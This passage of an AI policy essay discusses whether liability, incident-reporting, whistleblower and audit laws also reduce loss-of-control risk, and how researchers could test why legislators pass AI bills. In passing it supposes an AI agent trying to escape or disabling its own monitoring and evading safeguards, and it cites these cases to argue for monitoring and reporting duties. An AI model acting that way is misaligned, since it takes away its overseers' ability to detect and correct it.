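If laws aimed at present harms can also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, it matters less which risks lawmakers had in mind. Liability is the most promising case because it is popular and doesn't depend on anyone predicting how an AI system will fail. A company that must pay when its agent damages somebody's network has a reason to test and monitor its agents, and the same precautions could catch an agent that is trying to escape.

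But liability works worst for the largest disasters, which is part of what Wiener means when he says that punishment fails to deter them. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. Liability therefore gives it a financial reason to spend only about a tenth of what the danger would justify on prevention. In the worst cases of loss of control, there might be no working courts to hear the claim. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, although insurers can run out of money too.

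Incident reporting lets societies learn from near misses, which matters because they can't learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that ends them. Whether a reporting law helps depends on how it defines an incident. If chatbot operators have to report only conversations about suicide, the regulator won't learn about an agent that disabled its own monitoring. A duty to report any serious case of an AI system evading its safeguards would cover both users' safety and loss of control.

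Laws that protect whistleblowers or require independent audits could also reduce both present harms and the risk of losing control of AI. But most of the laws passed so far to address present harms, such as those on sexual deepfakes, do almost nothing to keep an AI agent under control.

### How to tell the explanations apart

*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state legislative committees, observes that little is known about which factors policymakers weigh when they legislate on AI. The competing explanations do make different predictions, though, which researchers could check:

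| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Public concern | Bills gain support after concern rises, especially from legislators in close contests |
| Industry lobbying | Bills weaken most where the affected companies lobby hardest, whichever risk they cover |
| Competition with China | Legislators reject rules that slow developers but accept equally popular rules that don't |
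| Ease of drafting | Harms with a clear culprit and victim get laws first, even if other harms worry people more |
| Expert influence | Bills follow expert reports and briefings, even when opinion hasn't changed |
| Lawmakers' own worries | Legislators' votes match their own beliefs about AI better than their constituents' beliefs |

The timing of California's two laws offers a rough first test. A state senator introduced SB 243 in January 2025, seven months before the surge in searches about AI regulation, so the surge can't have prompted the bill, although an earlier teenage suicide linked to a chatbot had made national news in late 2024. The surge may well have helped the bill pass that autumn and become stricter a year later. SB 53 passed at almost the same time, but general worry about AI had fallen over the previous two years, so its passage fits expert influence better than public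 concern.

Two laws are too few to show whether public concern explains what lawmakers chose. A better study would cover hundreds of bills in all 50 states and compare their progress with monthly polls on each risk. It would also have to separate the effect of public concern from that of news coverage, since a reported death can alarm voters and legislators on the same day.

Experiments on legislators avoid that problem. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and a control group received only background about the think tank. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for an online seminar. Compared with the control group, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, a difference too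 small to matter.

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers emailed lawmakers stories or facts about AI and tracked whether they clicked on a link. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. If lawmakers responded mainly to identifiable victims, stories like his should have clearly outperformed facts, but they didn't. Emails about ethics also did as well as those about economic competition, in both parties. But the researchers sent the emails in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and none of them was about loss of control. Clicks also may not predict votes, since clicking on a link is much easier than voting for a bill.

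An experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer comes closer to real decisions. He briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state, each on four real bills chosen at random from 16, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. This let him test whether a briefing changed a legislator's position on a bill.

Researchers could do the same with AI by giving some legislators an expert briefing on a frontier safety bill, others a poll of their own constituents' views on it, and a control group neither. If the poll alone increased support for the bill, legislators would have been misjudging or overlooking what voters wanted. If the briefing alone did, campaigners who want laws on loss of control would have less reason to change the public's mind first.
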